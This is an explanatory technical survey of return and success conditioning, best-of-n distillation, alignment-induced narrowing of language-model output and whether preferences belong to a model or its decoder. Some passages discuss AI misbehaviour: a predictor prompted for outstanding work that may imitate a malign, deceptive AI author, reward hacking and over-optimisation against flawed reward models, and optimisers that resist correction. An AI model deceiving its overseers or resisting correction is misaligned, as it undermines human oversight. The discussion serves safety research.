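Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a conditioned model can reliably achieve a target only if learning that an attempt reached it gives no information about the random events in that attempt. A return of 10 fails this test because it shows that the gamble succeeded.

Their own example is harsher than the one above. One action always returns 1, and two others are gambles that lose on average. Asking for exactly 1 doesn't help, because one of the gambles also returns 1 sometimes. A third of the attempts that earned 1 took this gamble, which loses 2.5 on average, so a model asked for 1 gets $-0.17$ on average.

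Their fix, ESPER, changes each recorded attempt's label to the average return of a group of attempts. A network sorts the attempts into groups, and training penalises it if the groups help a second network predict random events. For the gamble that pays 10, the ideal groups are "safe" and "gamble", with labels 1 and 0.5, so requesting the highest label gives the safe option. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 out of 1, CQL 0.70 and the decision transformer 0.57. The decision transformer did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5% of them. ESPER needs a decent model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to its settings.

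Other repairs replace the return with a different number. When there is an opponent, a high return may only show that the opponent played badly, so one method uses the return against the worst-case opponent as the label. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that this label is accurate only when each move has one possible result, so chance makes the label unreliable here too. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses estimates of each action's value to guide how the model responds to the target. These repairs bring back some of the value estimation that conditioning originally avoided.

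### Conditioning on success

Conditioning is more reliable when the label is a plain yes or no and success is what the developer wants. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exactly imitating the actions from successful attempts can't lower the success rate. The relative gain from changing a single decision equals the standard deviation of the available actions' success rates, divided by their mean and then squared. Russo calls this number the action-influence. It also equals the $\chi^2$ divergence of the new policy from the old one, a measure that heavily penalises making rare actions common.

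If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the data contain both equally often, conditioning on success raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. The method fails here because it barely changes the policy, and a developer can see this without running the new policy.

A developer can convert returns that aren't yes or no into successes and failures without teaching the policy to favour options for their occasional lucky payoffs. In the gamble example, the developer counts each attempt, safe or risky, as a success with probability equal to its payoff divided by 10. The safe option then succeeds 10% of the time and the gamble 5%, so a policy that imitates successes chooses the safe option with probability two thirds. The average payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.83, a gain of one ninth, which matches the formula. If the developer collects new data with the improved policy and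 repeats the process, the odds in favour of the safe option double each time, and its probability reaches 97% after five rounds.

Developers more often set a threshold and count every return above it as a success. Russo's example has 100 options, used equally. One reliably returns about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but usually return close to 0 or 1. If the volatile options' returns all follow a distribution from the middle of Russo's range, a moderately demanding threshold such as 0.8 speeds up learning. It raises the reliable option's share from 1% to about 3%, compared with 1.8% under the conversion that preserves the average. A very demanding threshold such as 0.99 selects for volatility and lowers that share to 0.2%, because the volatile options exceed 0.99 about four times as often as the reliable one.

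### Quality labels for language models

Text generation meets the predictability condition unusually well, because the token a model picks is always the token added to the text. Chance can still affect the score. For example, one kind of joke might get 7 out of 10 from every reader, while another gets 10 from one reader in five and 3 from the rest. A model trained on single ratings and asked for a 10 would write the second kind, even though its average rating is only 4.4. In a conversation, the user's replies are another source of chance.

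Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) applied return conditioning to GPT-2 Large in *Quark*. They sampled texts, scored them with a toxicity classifier, sorted them into five equal groups by score, and put a marker for its group in front of each text. They then trained the model to predict the texts given their markers, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. For the next round, they sampled new texts using the marker for the least toxic group and added them to the collection.

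These results use the same test as the DExperts experiment, in which a classifier looks for at least one toxic text among 25 continuations. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a larger GPT-2 model, so a lower number suggests more fluent writing:

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 |
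| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Quark was trained on rewards from the same classifier that measured toxicity, which biases the comparison with DExperts in Quark's favour. Human raters found Quark's texts less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Against PPO's texts, both figures were 12%.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labeled the training data from the start of training. They put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of every sentence or line, based on an automatic score, and then had the model generate text after a "good" marker. The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of their output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

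Deleting the bad text also worked well against unwanted output, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method tested. With markers, the model can learn from the bad text without imitating it. Introducing the markers early also helped. On a measure of leaked personal information, the model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for one that began with half of the usual training and saw markers only afterwards.

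The markers gave incomplete protection. When another language model searched for prompts that would elicit bad output, the scores for bad output kept rising over ten rounds without levelling off. Markers also reduced the variety of the text, and the model did worse on a programming test than one with ordinary training. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 later got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of its training data.

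Current training mostly conditions without a marker. According to Russo, a core part of how developers now finish language models is to sample many answers, keep the good ones and train on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also interprets reinforcement learning from human feedback as conditioning on preferred outcomes. The mathematics supports this interpretation. If a text with reward $r$ counts as a success with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, then conditioning on success gives exactly the tilted distribution.

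In all these methods, a classifier or rater ranks the text, and training stores that ranking in the weights. When the markers are explicit, the person who writes the prompt chooses which end of the ranking to request. Prompting the same model with the "bad" marker could presumably make it write toxic text.

### Asking a predictor for unusually good work

A base model's training data contains many clues to quality that nobody added on purpose, such as prizes, reviews and journal names. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using these clues in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor of what text the world will contain, and suggest prompts that make useful work the likely continuation. For example, a prompt could describe a researcher starting a project and then introduce the results from a year later. To continue the text, the model has to predict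 what the researcher would have found. Hubinger and colleagues consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from such models.

Conditioning is difficult because a predictor given an observation also infers what caused it. If told that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it will infer that the treasure is there today. In another example, a model is told that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it may infer that he went home to his family, but if it has the information that he grew up there, it may infer that there was an earthquake. The person who wrote the prompt may not have intended either inference.

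Their main worry is that the model may predict the output of another AI system, possibly a malign one, without the user knowing. High performance is evidence about who or what wrote the text. Suppose that one report in 1,000 on some subject comes from an AI, that the AI's reports are outstanding half of the time, and that people's reports are outstanding once in 10,000. Then the probability that an outstanding report comes from an AI is

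$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.0001} \approx 83\%$$

Requesting outstanding reports instead of ordinary ones would shift the output from almost always human work to mostly AI work. Jermyn argues that stronger selection with quantilizers favours unusual and possibly deceptive authors, and his argument applies equally to selection through the prompt.

As a remedy, Hubinger and colleagues propose adding conditions that make a human author more likely. If such conditions reduced the AI's share of all reports to one in a million, the probability in the example would fall to 0.5%. But a prompt can only supply observations, and an observation can be false. A date or web address in the prompt is text that somebody could have faked. Similarly, a prompt that mentions a report's glowing reviews selects for work that people praised, including fraudulent work that fooled the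 reviewers.

The worry also depends on the model being a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues think this is a plausible description of pretrained models but are unsure whether it fits models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. If it doesn't, a request for excellent work may act more like an instruction than like evidence about an author.

### Realised returns and expected returns

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that building a quantilizer is trivial if the training data include rewards, since one can simply ask for a reward in the top 5% of those observed. This is close to a quantilizer, but it ranks attempts by what they happened to earn. A quantilizer that ranks actions by expected utility behaves differently in the gamble:

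| Fraction kept | Average payoff, ranking by realised return | Average payoff, ranking by expected return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Top 50% | 0.975 | 1 |
| Top 10% | 0.875 | 1 |
| Top 5% | 0.75 | 1 |
| Top 2.5% | 0.50 | 1 |

The winning gambles make up 2.5% of all attempts and have the highest realised returns. As the selected top fraction shrinks, they make up a larger share of it, until it contains only winning gambles.

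For a single choice, the quantilizer's bound on hidden harm still holds, because conditioning on the top fraction $q$ of returns makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the data. But the resulting distribution no longer has the highest expected utility possible under that cap. Ranking by return and ranking by expected utility agree when each action has only one possible result, as when a fixed reward model scores a finished text.

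A system that ranks options by expected return has to estimate those returns, and the highest estimate will tend to be too high. Chen and colleagues suggest that the decision transformer avoids this problem because it never optimises a learned value. In the gamble example, if the data contain only 20 gambles, their average payoff exceeds 1 about 7.5% of the time, and the ranking then wrongly favours the gamble. With 200 gambles this almost never happens, but a model asked for a return of 10 would still gamble every time.

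## Training a network to reproduce what search selected

Return-conditioned models learn from whatever attempts have been recorded. A developer can also make better examples by running a slow procedure such as tree search or best-of-n, then train a network to produce the selected outputs directly. Researchers call this distillation. The trained network gives similar answers without the search or the reward model that ranked the candidates.

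### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described a loop that they call expert iteration. A tree search acts as the expert and a neural network as the apprentice. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which provides a set of positions.
2. The search, guided by the apprentice, analyses each position.
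3. The apprentice trains to predict the result of the search.
4. The improved apprentice guides the next round of searches.

AlphaZero learns through the same kind of loop. Its network also trains to predict who will win, which gives the search its value estimates.

Anthony and colleagues got better results by training a network on the share of visits each move received in the search than by training it on the move the search chose. Suppose the search tries one move 5,100 times and another 4,900 times. A network trained on visit shares learns that the two moves are nearly equal, rather than that the second is wrong. In their tests on Hex, a board game about connecting opposite edges, both kinds of network failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 points stronger on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 57% against the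 other.

Three further batches of training positions, taken from games the network itself had played, added another 120 points. A network that makes mistakes reaches positions the expert would have avoided, so it needs examples of what to do there. The final network played without search, using greedy decoding to always take its most probable move. It won 87 of 162 games, a statistical tie, against the search it had imitated, which used 10,000 simulations per move.

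When Anthony and colleagues used this network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of games against the unguided one. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

Repeating the loop gradually removes the influence of the original network. The penalty for leaving the prior is equally strong in every round, but each new prior is the result of the previous search. In the earlier tree search example, the prior gave the plane 40%, the plane had a value of 0.6 and the train 0.5, and 100 simulations raised the plane's share to 64%. If the network learns this result exactly and guides the next search, the share rises to 80%, and after a third round to 90%. A single search from the original prior would need about 3,000 simulations to reach 90%.

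*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) uses a best-of-100 search, rather than a tree search, as the expert for control problems. The search simulates the first 20 time steps of each candidate action, discards the failures, and ranks the rest by the reward so far plus the future reward predicted by a value network. Each round collects demonstrations on 1,000 new problems and fine-tunes the policy and value networks on them.

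### Fitting a model to the best-of-n distribution

For language models, the usual expert is best-of-n. Developers can train a model towards its output directly, because the earlier formula, $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$, gives the exact probability of each text. With $F(y)$ and $F^-(y)$ again the chances that a plain sample scores no higher than $y$ and strictly lower, the formula factorises into

$$q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\;F(y)^{n-1}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{F^-(y)}{F(y)}\right)^{i-1}$$

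*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, derived this form. The factor $F(y)^{n-1}$ penalises texts that many samples outscore. The sum lies between 1 and $n$ and accounts for the chance of drawing the same text more than once. For the first train wording in the best-of-4 example, the three factors are 0.24, 0.885 and 2.73, which multiply to give the 0.581 in the earlier table.

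This has the form of a tilted distribution. Best-of-n is therefore the exact solution of KL-penalised reward training with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$ and a reward of roughly $\ln F(y)$, the logarithm of the text's rank among plain samples. This objective mostly discourages bad texts, because moving a text from the bottom hundredth to the median raises the reward by $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$, while moving it from the median to the top adds only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

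Rescaling the scores doesn't change the rank, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward hacking less likely. Using the rank should help when scores are far too large, but a text that the reward model wrongly ranks first still gets the highest possible reward.

There are two standard ways to fit a model $\pi$ to $q$. Fine-tuning on the winning texts minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$, which penalises the model for giving low probability to texts that best-of-n produces. Reinforcement learning with the rank reward minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$, which penalises the model for producing texts that best-of-n rarely produces. Both methods would give the same result if the model could match $q$ exactly. Because a real model can't, fine-tuning tends to spread its probability too widely, and reinforcement learning may concentrate it on too few texts. Sessa and colleagues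 used an equal mixture of the two objectives, which came close to best-of-8 by both measures in a summarisation test.

BOND also uses the fact that taking the best of $n$ samples from a best-of-$n$ distribution is the same as taking the best of $n^2$ samples from the original. It repeatedly distils best-of-2 from a slowly updated copy of the model, and ten exact rounds of this would equal best-of-1,024. The practical version draws one text from the model and two from the copy. The model's text gets a reward of $-\ln 16$ if it scores below both of the copy's texts, and zero otherwise. A text of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 16 = \ln\tfrac{1}{2}$, which is the log-rank it should get.

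Repeated rounds of weak selection add up to strong selection. With the Lyon reward model that ranks the second plane wording first, exact distillation of best-of-4 gives a model that recommends the train 83% of the time. A second round lowers this to 52%, a third to 7% and a fourth to almost zero. Each round draws only four texts per prompt, but four rounds together select as strongly as best-of-256, so a flawed reward model would cause as much over-optimisation as it would with best-of-256.

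### How well the copies work

In 2024, Sessa and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters using BOND, and compared it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm run at four penalty strengths. They reported that BOND got more reward for the same KL divergence than the standard algorithm did at any of the four. Google used BOND for several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) fitted the same distribution with the reinforcement learning objective alone. They estimated the ranks from samples before training began, and found that 250 samples per prompt were enough. After that, $n$ is only a number in the objective, so raising it requires no extra samples. On film reviews and on summaries of Reddit posts, their models came closer to best-of-n than any other trained model, but none matched it. For one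 post, a separate and larger reward model scored the original model's summary at 3.08, the summary from ordinary reinforcement learning at 4.59, the one from their method at 6.79 and the one from actual best-of-100 at 9.18.

Sampling temperature still affected the results after training. In the summarisation test, the method clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but their win rates were similar at 0.75 and 1. At the higher temperatures, two other preference-trained models lost most of their advantage over the original model.

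Fine-tuning only on the best of the $n$ samples works surprisingly badly. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) found that it helped only marginally, and Amini and colleagues also got poor results. The best sample alone contains no information about the samples it was chosen over, so BoNBoN adds a comparison between the best and worst samples.

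Developers have good reason to accept a model that imperfectly imitates the choices of selection when selection itself would be too slow. A live voice system using best-of-n can't start speaking until every candidate is complete. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) therefore generates alternatives to the weakest turns in real dialogues and trains the model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring alternatives.

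Keeping the selector can work better than training a network to replace it, if there is time to run it. *FASTER* (2026) compares its own method of selecting among candidate actions with a policy trained to output the highest-valued action directly. The trained policy did substantially worse. The paper attributes this to the value function changing during training, so that the policy had to keep relearning which action was best.

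Another option is to train the model for use with best-of-n. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this with distillation, which trains the model to work without the selector and in one round can at most match best-of-n from the starting model. Selection-aware training instead applies the loss to the text that best-of-n returns. With 16 samples and a perfect judge, a model that solves every problem 20% of the time succeeds on 97% of them, while a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest stays at 60%. Selection-aware training therefore rewards variety. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), distilling best-of-16 into a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model improved its best-of-n accuracy on mathematics, but selection-aware training improved it more.

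### The branching factor

If training moves selection into the weights, the model's own distribution should become narrower. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor,

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the whole output in nats and $N$ is its length in tokens. $B$ is the effective number of options at each step. If every token were a fair choice between two options, $B$ would be 2, and if every choice were split 90 to 10, it would be 1.38.

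Nobody can compute the entropy over all possible texts, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 samples per prompt. For long texts, they used the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the text grows. They sampled at temperature 1 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9, so the results describe the model combined with a mild truncation rule.

They compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news, stories, writing with forbidden words, and prompts made of random characters, with further checks on OLMo 2 and Qwen models. Alignment tuning cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and sometimes tenfold at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. These differences multiply with every token, so halving the branching factor divides the effective number of 100-token texts by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

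A narrower distribution leaves the decoder with fewer options, so changing the decoder should matter less. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics exam questions, comparing a moderate setting (temperature 0.6, nucleus threshold 0.9) with plain sampling. The last column gives the branching factor at the moderate setting:

| Model | Moderate setting | Plain sampling | Relative drop | Branching factor |
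|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, aligned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% | 1.35 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% | 1.23 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that aligned models typically lose less than 10%. The aligned 70B model fits that conclusion, but the aligned 8B model lost 20%, slightly more than the *base* 70B model. At both sizes the aligned model was less sensitive than the base model, but alignment removed most of the relative drop at 70B and only a little over a third of it at 8B.

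The branching factor explains some of the difference in how much accuracy the models lost. Two of the models have the same value, 1.31, and lost almost the same share of their accuracy. But the reasoning model has the lowest value in the table and lost three times as much as the aligned 70B model. How much an unlikely token lowers accuracy also depends on how well the model recovers from it, which the branching factor doesn't measure.

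Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model only to imitate example replies, often caused most of the drop in branching factor, so a low branching factor doesn't show that a model has learned a reward model's ranking. In one series of models writing stories, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training then lowered it only to 2.17. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model showed a similar pattern, but preference training had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter version.

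### Steering with a few words

Yang and colleagues suspected that the base model can already produce text with few likely next tokens at each step, and that alignment tuning mainly steers the output toward such text. To test this, they had the base Llama 3 70B write answers, with the aligned 8B model supplying a single word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. The aligned model supplied most of these words early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then fell. Because the aligned model was much smaller than the base model, superior knowledge can't explain its effect.

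The experiment supports the claim about narrowness, but it is weaker evidence that the aligned model's choices were already present before alignment. The branching factor tends to fall as any model continues its own text, even after a prompt of random characters, and two models can write equally predictable answers with different content.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the opening of an answer affects accuracy. Their Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning almost always began with the word "Alright", while 16 answers from the base model had 15.6 different openings on average. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. Also using the trained model's later choices, at the few places where the two models' top tokens differed, added another 5.2 points, so most of the gain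 depended on choices that the base model would not have made by itself.

### New abilities or higher probabilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give solutions it could already find. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, it solves about 5 of them, and with 256 attempts it solves practically all of them. Suppose training then produces a model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. The trained model does far better than the base model with one attempt per problem but worse with 256, because extra attempts don't help it solve the remaining 40.

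According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that training with automatically checked answers often raised pass@1 but didn't extend what the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. One reason to expect this limit is that training has no success to reinforce when none of the sampled answers to a problem is correct.

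On the AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues' trained model was still ahead of the base model after 16 attempts, solving 40.0% against 30.0%. After 256 attempts it had solved 61.4%, while the base model had solved 67.5% when about 4% of its tokens came from the trained model. The trained model had evidently lost some solutions that this mixture could still reach. Results with many attempts need some caution, though, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

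*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the view that training creates new abilities. It argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills on problems the model can already solve, and that the model then combines these skills into chains of reasoning it would not have produced before. This is plausible because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half of the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising each step to 90% raises the success rate to 12%. A test with 256 attempts would then show a new ability, although training only raised the probability of steps the model already knew.

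The two sides are therefore partly disagreeing about a threshold. A softmax model gives every finite text some probability, so every solution is already possible before training. Training changes whether a solution is probable enough for anyone to find it by sampling.

Huang and colleagues put this dependence into their theory of sharpening, where training moves a model towards the answers to which it already gives the highest probability. If $y^*(x)$ is the most probable answer to a prompt, they measure coverage by

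$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

and prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from the model's samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to $C$. For the trip to Lyon, $C$ is $1/0.36 \approx 2.8$. For 100-token answers with an average log-probability of $\ln 0.6$, it is about $10^{22}$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar answers can avoid this cost, but their proof requires the set of possible models to have a simple structure, and real networks may not have it.

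Huang and colleagues also trained models on the most probable of 50 sampled answers, with no outside judge. Relative to greedy decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy rose by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on a logic test and 2% on school mathematics. A Mistral model gained 9% on competition mathematics, with an uncertainty of nearly 6 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose combinations of model and test that had already done well with best-of-50 and reported the best version from each training run. Still, the results show that concentrating probability on a model's likeliest answers can improve accuracy without new information about which answers are right.

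When the base model almost never solves a problem, training has few correct samples on which to concentrate probability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that the model needs some external structure before it can learn anything from rewards on such problems, and that a curriculum can provide it.

### A habit, a ranking or a search

Distillation trains a network to reproduce outputs, and different internal procedures can produce the same outputs. Suppose best-of-16, with a reward for fast journeys, selects the train for every training prompt about Lyon. The network may learn to write "train" whenever "Lyon" appears. It may learn to rank journeys by speed, and so switch to the plane if told that repairs have doubled the train's travel time. Or it may learn to search, working out the total time of an unfamiliar route with several changes before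 it recommends anything. All three procedures would fit the training data equally well.

A developer can test whether the network has learned a habit or the selector's ranking by giving it prompts that the selector never scored during training. The selector should then score the possible answers to those prompts, because comparing the network's answers with common sense isn't enough. If the reward model itself ranks the train first when the line is closed, a network that recommends the train may have learned the ranking perfectly.

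Amini and colleagues ran a mild version of this test. They trained their summarisers on posts from two Reddit forums about relationships and tested them on other forums as well. Results on the other forums were mostly no worse, so the models had learned more than responses to particular posts or topics. However, a model would also pass this test if it had only learned a fixed style of summary that the reward model scores highly on any forum. A harder test would use posts where that style leaves out the most important fact.

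In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, forcing a single word reproduced about a third of the gain from training, so part of what training added was a habit. The trained model also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Inserting such words into the base model's answers by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices, which depended on the problem in a way that the rules missed.

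Some kinds of search can't fit into a single pass through a network. Huang and colleagues cite proofs that training can't in general remove the need for a long chain of dependent steps. Best-of-n is easier to distil in this respect, because its candidates don't depend on one another. In a tree search, each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones. A language model can write such steps out as text, but a chess or Hex network that picks its move in one pass has only a fixed number of layers to compute them.

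Such a network can still look ahead to some extent. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines tree search with a policy network, as AlphaZero does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) analyses a version of the policy network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. This network takes one board position and outputs a probability for every legal move, without search. It handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles tokens, so researchers can examine what it computes about a particular square. They can also use activation patching, which replaces those internal values with values from an altered position, to see whether the chosen move changes.

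Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found correlational and causal evidence that Leela's choice of move in many tactically complex positions depends on some form of look-ahead, not just on memorised good-looking moves. But they studied look-ahead along a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. They also chose unusually complex positions and caution that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do.

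An experiment showing that a network like this searches would have to find at least two continuations inside it, each with an estimate of its outcome. Lowering the estimate for the preferred continuation should then make the network switch to the other one. Changing the rules would be a useful check that doesn't require looking inside the network. If capturing a queen lost the game, a search that used the new rule would avoid such captures immediately, while a network that had only stored the old search's choices would keep making them.

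## Whether the preference belongs to the model, the decoder or both

A network distilled from best-of-16 may recommend the train to Lyon exactly as often as best-of-16 does. Best-of-16 ranks journeys with a reward model that a developer could delete, whereas the distilled network's ranking, if it learned one, is in its weights. The recommendations alone don't show which system produced them, so it isn't obvious whether the preference belongs to the model, the decoder or both.

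On one view, the model only predicts, and something else chooses. On a second, only the model and decoder together can have preferences. On a third, the model itself has preferences, which decoders reveal more or less clearly. On a fourth, no way of attributing the preference is more correct than another.

### The model as a predictor

On the predictor view, a base model resembles the laws of physics, which govern both a passenger who hates flying and a pilot who loves it without having either preference. The same weights can continue the passenger's diary or the pilot's memoirs, and the preferences in the text belong to the characters rather than the model. Some writers on AI safety call such a model a simulator.

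In *FAQ*, the AI safety writer porby calls a system goal agnostic if it meets two conditions. Nobody can describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. A system with a switch that selects between a program that does nothing and a program that seeks the worst possible outcomes meets the first condition, because its aims depend on the switch, but fails the second. A language model's prompt is also a switch, but it has so many positions that a random one is extremely unlikely to select the harmful program.

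The best argument for this view comes from how base models learn. Suppose a model learns to predict both chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If the antichess players' aims affected the model's predictions in ordinary chess games, those predictions would get worse, and training would correct them. Each preference therefore comes to affect predictions only in its own context. As the training data grow to include other games, players of every level, diaries and computer logs, fewer preferences apply in every context.

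Ordinary predictive training also never runs a decoder. The network predicts each token of a text that already exists, so its predictions can't affect what comes next. If it favoured a token that would make later text easier to predict, it would score worse on that token and gain nothing later. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions over a whole generated text could encourage this, because the model's earlier outputs would affect its later ones.

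*FAQ* argues that two systems can behave identically on one task and very differently elsewhere. It therefore matters whether a chess model is optimising to win or only predicting the moves of somebody who wants to, even if the difference may seem irrelevant to an opponent. A predictor conditioned on expert play wins at chess. An optimiser with unlimited computing power whose only aim is to avoid losing also wins, but it might find ways to avoid losing that have nothing to do with the board.

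The view has more trouble with preferences that don't depend on the prompt. In a footnote, porby concedes that a predictor trained on all of humanity would keep any preference that everybody shares, and so would not strictly be goal agnostic. Fine-tuning a model to be a helpful assistant may also build in values that show up without being prompted. Porby suspected only a slight departure from the ideal predictor in the 2023 chat versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Heavy reinforcement learning with rare, distant rewards seemed riskier, because such rewards do little to constrain the goals a model learns. Developers have since trained reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers, which come only after a long text, so the argument from predictive training is of little use for judging those models.

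### The model and decoder as one agent

Without a decoder, a language model produces only a list of numbers, and plain sampling is one of many rules for turning them into text. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) describes a language model as a policy, with tokens as actions and the text so far as the state. This description treats the model's probabilities as if they were already choices. Since the choices also depend on the decoder, perhaps only the model and decoder together can have preferences.

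Some behaviour appears only with certain combinations of model and decoder. Exact search returns empty translations when a model spreads its probability over thousands of good translations. Sampling from the same model almost always avoids empty translations, and so does exact search with a model that gives most of its probability to a single good translation.

In the discussion of *FAQ*, one commenter proposes a tree search in which the user supplies the evaluation function, and porby agrees that a version of it could be goal agnostic before the user supplies that function. But an agent assembled from goal-agnostic parts will almost certainly have goals, even though the model inside it still has none, so the answer depends on whether we mean the model or the whole agent.

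Another commenter imagines a person running as software, whose boss restarts the program whenever the person's preferences override the boss's. In porby's view, the person still has preferences, and the person and boss together express the person's preferences filtered by the boss's. The language model is like the person and the reward model is like the boss when a decoder keeps sampling until a text reaches a set score.

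The model and the decoder can both be necessary to produce an output without both contributing to the ranking. Plain sampling is a decoding rule that somebody chose, but it leaves every probability unchanged, so any lean in its output comes from the model. A developer whose system recommends too many flights has to decide whether to retrain the language model or replace the decoder's reward model, and knowing that the two act together doesn't help with that decision.

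### The model as the owner of a value system

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large language models have coherent values of their own. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and counted the answers over repeated samples.

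To turn the counts into utilities, they used a random-utility model in which the utility of each outcome $o$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$. A choice between $x$ and $y$ depends on the gap between their means, measured in standard deviations of the difference:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The model picks $x$ with a probability equal to the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $d$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks $x$ 84% of the time. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked mainly about those whose order was still unclear.

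If the answers were arbitrary, no set of utilities would predict them well. Utilities fit the answers better as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$, made up less than 1% of triples for the largest models, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin flip.

These results cover models from 2024 or earlier, but they are good evidence that the ranking doesn't come from the decoder. The answer is a single letter, so no search or reward model chooses among candidates. Repeated sampling only estimates a probability that the language model has already computed.

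The ranking also carried over to some new situations, as the working definition of a preference requires. For more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. This held even when the prompt didn't state the odds, such as those of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. When models could answer freely about choices such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. That is far from always, but they had many more than two possible answers.

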